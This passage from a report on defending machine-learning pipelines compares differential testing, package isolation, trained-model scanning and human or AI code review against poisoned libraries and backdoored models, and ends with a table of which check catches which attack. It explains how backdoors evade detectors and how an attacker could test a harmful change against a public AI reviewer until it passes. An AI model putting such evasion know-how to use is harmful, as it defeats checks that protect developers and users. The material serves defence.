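If the results of the two training runs differ, either the installed copy changed the training or some source of variation remains. The 0.3-point loss of accuracy that would otherwise take 174 runs to detect would be obvious after one. The results of Coakley and colleagues suggest that the hardware and all other software must be identical in both runs. The second run doubles the cost of training, so the method suits small models better than large ones. It does not detect code that acts only during prediction.

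### Running one model on two frameworks

Testers can also use differential testing, which means giving two libraries the same input and comparing their outputs. It needs no written specification, because each library's output can be checked against the other's. For the stop sign in the road-sign example, the correct loss function gives 0.13 and the poisoned one gives 2.25, so a comparison with TensorFlow would expose an altered copy of PyTorch. The same method would have caught the Keras averaging bug, because another library would have given 9.67 where Keras gave 9.5.

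Two libraries rarely give identical answers because they round differently, so a tester comparing them sets a tolerance. If one library gives "stop" a score of 2.000001 and the other gives 2.000003, a tolerance of 0.0001 lets the difference pass. The tolerance can be small for a single function or prediction, but it has to be larger for a whole training run because tiny differences grow during training.

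Differential testing is good at finding faults that affect ordinary inputs, so it suits accidental mistakes. It would miss a trigger of four exact pixel values for the same reason other random tests do. It would also miss the compiler attack by Chen and colleagues, which hardly changed the model's answers on ordinary pictures.

The method is stronger if the developer keeps running both frameworks after the model is in use. When the attacker submits a picture with the trigger, the altered framework gives the attacker's class and the other framework gives the correct one. The program can then raise an alarm and keep the picture, which would show investigators the trigger. Running both frameworks roughly doubles the computation for each prediction, which may be acceptable for a classifier that reads cheques or scans baggage.

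Comparing two frameworks does not reveal a change that affects both equally. If training has already put a backdoor into the weights, both frameworks will calculate the same wrong answer from them. The same happens if the backdoor is in the architecture and the developer exports one model to both. Both frameworks may also receive images from the same copy of Pillow or use the same copy of NumPy, and the comparison is not an independent check on that shared code.

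### Keeping packages apart

Isolation limits the effects of a change but does not detect it. An untrusted package that runs as a separate program cannot overwrite PyTorch's functions in the way Gao and colleagues describe. On a training computer with no internet connection and no stored passwords, the payloads in the recorded attacks would have had little to steal and no easy way to send it out.

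The framework itself is the hardest part to isolate, because it needs the data, the labels and the weights to train the model. A poisoned loss function would work just as well on a computer with no network connection. Chen and Pattabiraman's attack uses the finished model to carry private information out of such a computer.

The isolated environments that LiteLLM introduced for its build steps after March did not help in October, because the attacker could log in as engineers who were allowed to change all of them. The attacker apparently took the engineers' tokens from the logs of an internal server that was open to the internet.

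### Scanning the trained model

If nobody has caught the change in the code, a developer can still look for its effects in the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of TrojAI, the largest organised trial of such methods described here. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the programme in 2020. Several teams built detectors, and separate teams tested them on models the builders had not seen. The programme began with image classifiers and later added language models and systems trained by trial and error.

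Weight analysis and trigger inversion stood out. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has reference models for comparison. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the statistics becomes too small to find. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It needs far more computing than weight analysis but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

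Reese and colleagues also found "natural trojans", which are weaknesses that a model learns from training that nobody has tampered with. If every cow in the training images stands on grass, a classifier may respond to the grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, and a detector may flag it as one. Detectors built for images often failed on text, and the teams needed a lot of work to adapt them. The report describes the older detection methods as obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search.

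False alarms are a serious problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, it would flag 9 of the 10 backdoored ones and about 500 of the 9,990 clean ones. Only 9 of the 509 flagged models, or 1.8%, would have a backdoor. These rates are hypothetical, but any detector with a similar false-alarm rate would have the same problem.

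TrojAI focused on models obtained from others, and a poisoned library adds two problems. The attacker's code runs during training, so it can train the model to evade a known detector, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did with Neural Cleanse. If the developer also uses the library to train the reference models for weight analysis, they may all contain the same backdoor, in which case the suspect model will look normal beside them. The developer should therefore train the reference models with a different installation of the library.

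Even when a backdoor has been found, removing it completely is an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. The methods they tried reduced the threat, but nobody could be sure that a treated model was clean, so retraining is safer.

### Review by people and by AI systems

A harmful change in a library's public source will pass the hash, signature and rebuild checks, so someone has to read the code to find it. Reviewers often miss small numerical errors, as the Keras bugs show. In Langford and colleagues' study, the participants, who were mostly students, missed most of the backdoored components.

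Flaws are also harder to catch when they are spread across the code. Tambon and colleagues could trace 29 of the silent bugs to a specific repair, and about half of these repairs combined several kinds of change, often in different parts of the code. If accidental bugs can be spread out like this, an attacker could also split a harmful change across several proposals, each of which looks reasonable on its own.

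AI systems could help review the large quantity of code. In Langford and colleagues' study, language models found the backdoors more often than people did, but the experiment was small and used architecture files rather than changes to a framework. If an AI reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of the 2,995 changes in PyTorch 2.14, maintainers would have about 30 false alarms to check, which is realistic. At 20%, they would have about 600 and would probably start to ignore its warnings.

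An AI reviewer's detection rate in such a trial would matter less than its detection rate against an attacker who knows about it. If the AI system is publicly available, the attacker can privately test versions of the harmful change on it until one passes, then propose that version to the project. An attacker can't test unlimited versions on a human reviewer in this way.

### Which checks apply to which changes

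The table shows how well each check catches a change in five places where an attacker could alter code. "Trigger" means that a check works only on an input that activates the hidden code.

| Check | Library's public source | Published package only | Another package in the same program | Copied architecture file | Deep-learning compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Large losses only | Large losses only | Large losses only | Large losses only | Large losses only |
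| Pinned version with hash | Protects until the next update | Protects until the next update | Protects until the next update | Protects if the pinned copy was clean | Protects until the next update |
| Signature | No | Only if made outside the project's pipeline | Only if made outside its project's pipeline | No | Only if made outside the project's pipeline |
| Attestation compared with the expected source | No | If the record shows a wrong source or build | If the record shows a wrong source or build | No | If the record shows a wrong source or build |
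| Rebuilding from source | No | Yes, except for closed components | If the package differs from its source | No | If the compiler differs from its source |
| Repeating training with a rebuilt copy | No | If the change affects training | If the second run leaves the package out | No | No |
| Second framework during use | Prediction code, with trigger | Prediction code, with trigger | Prediction code, with trigger | No, if both run the same architecture | With trigger |
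| Running packages separately | No | Limits theft | Stops it overwriting functions | No | No |
| Scanning the trained model | Sometimes, if the weights change | Sometimes, if the weights change | Sometimes, if the weights change | Unreliable | Only if the scan covers the compiled model |
| Expert or AI review of the source | Possible | No | If the harmful code is in its source | Possible | If the harmful code is in its source |
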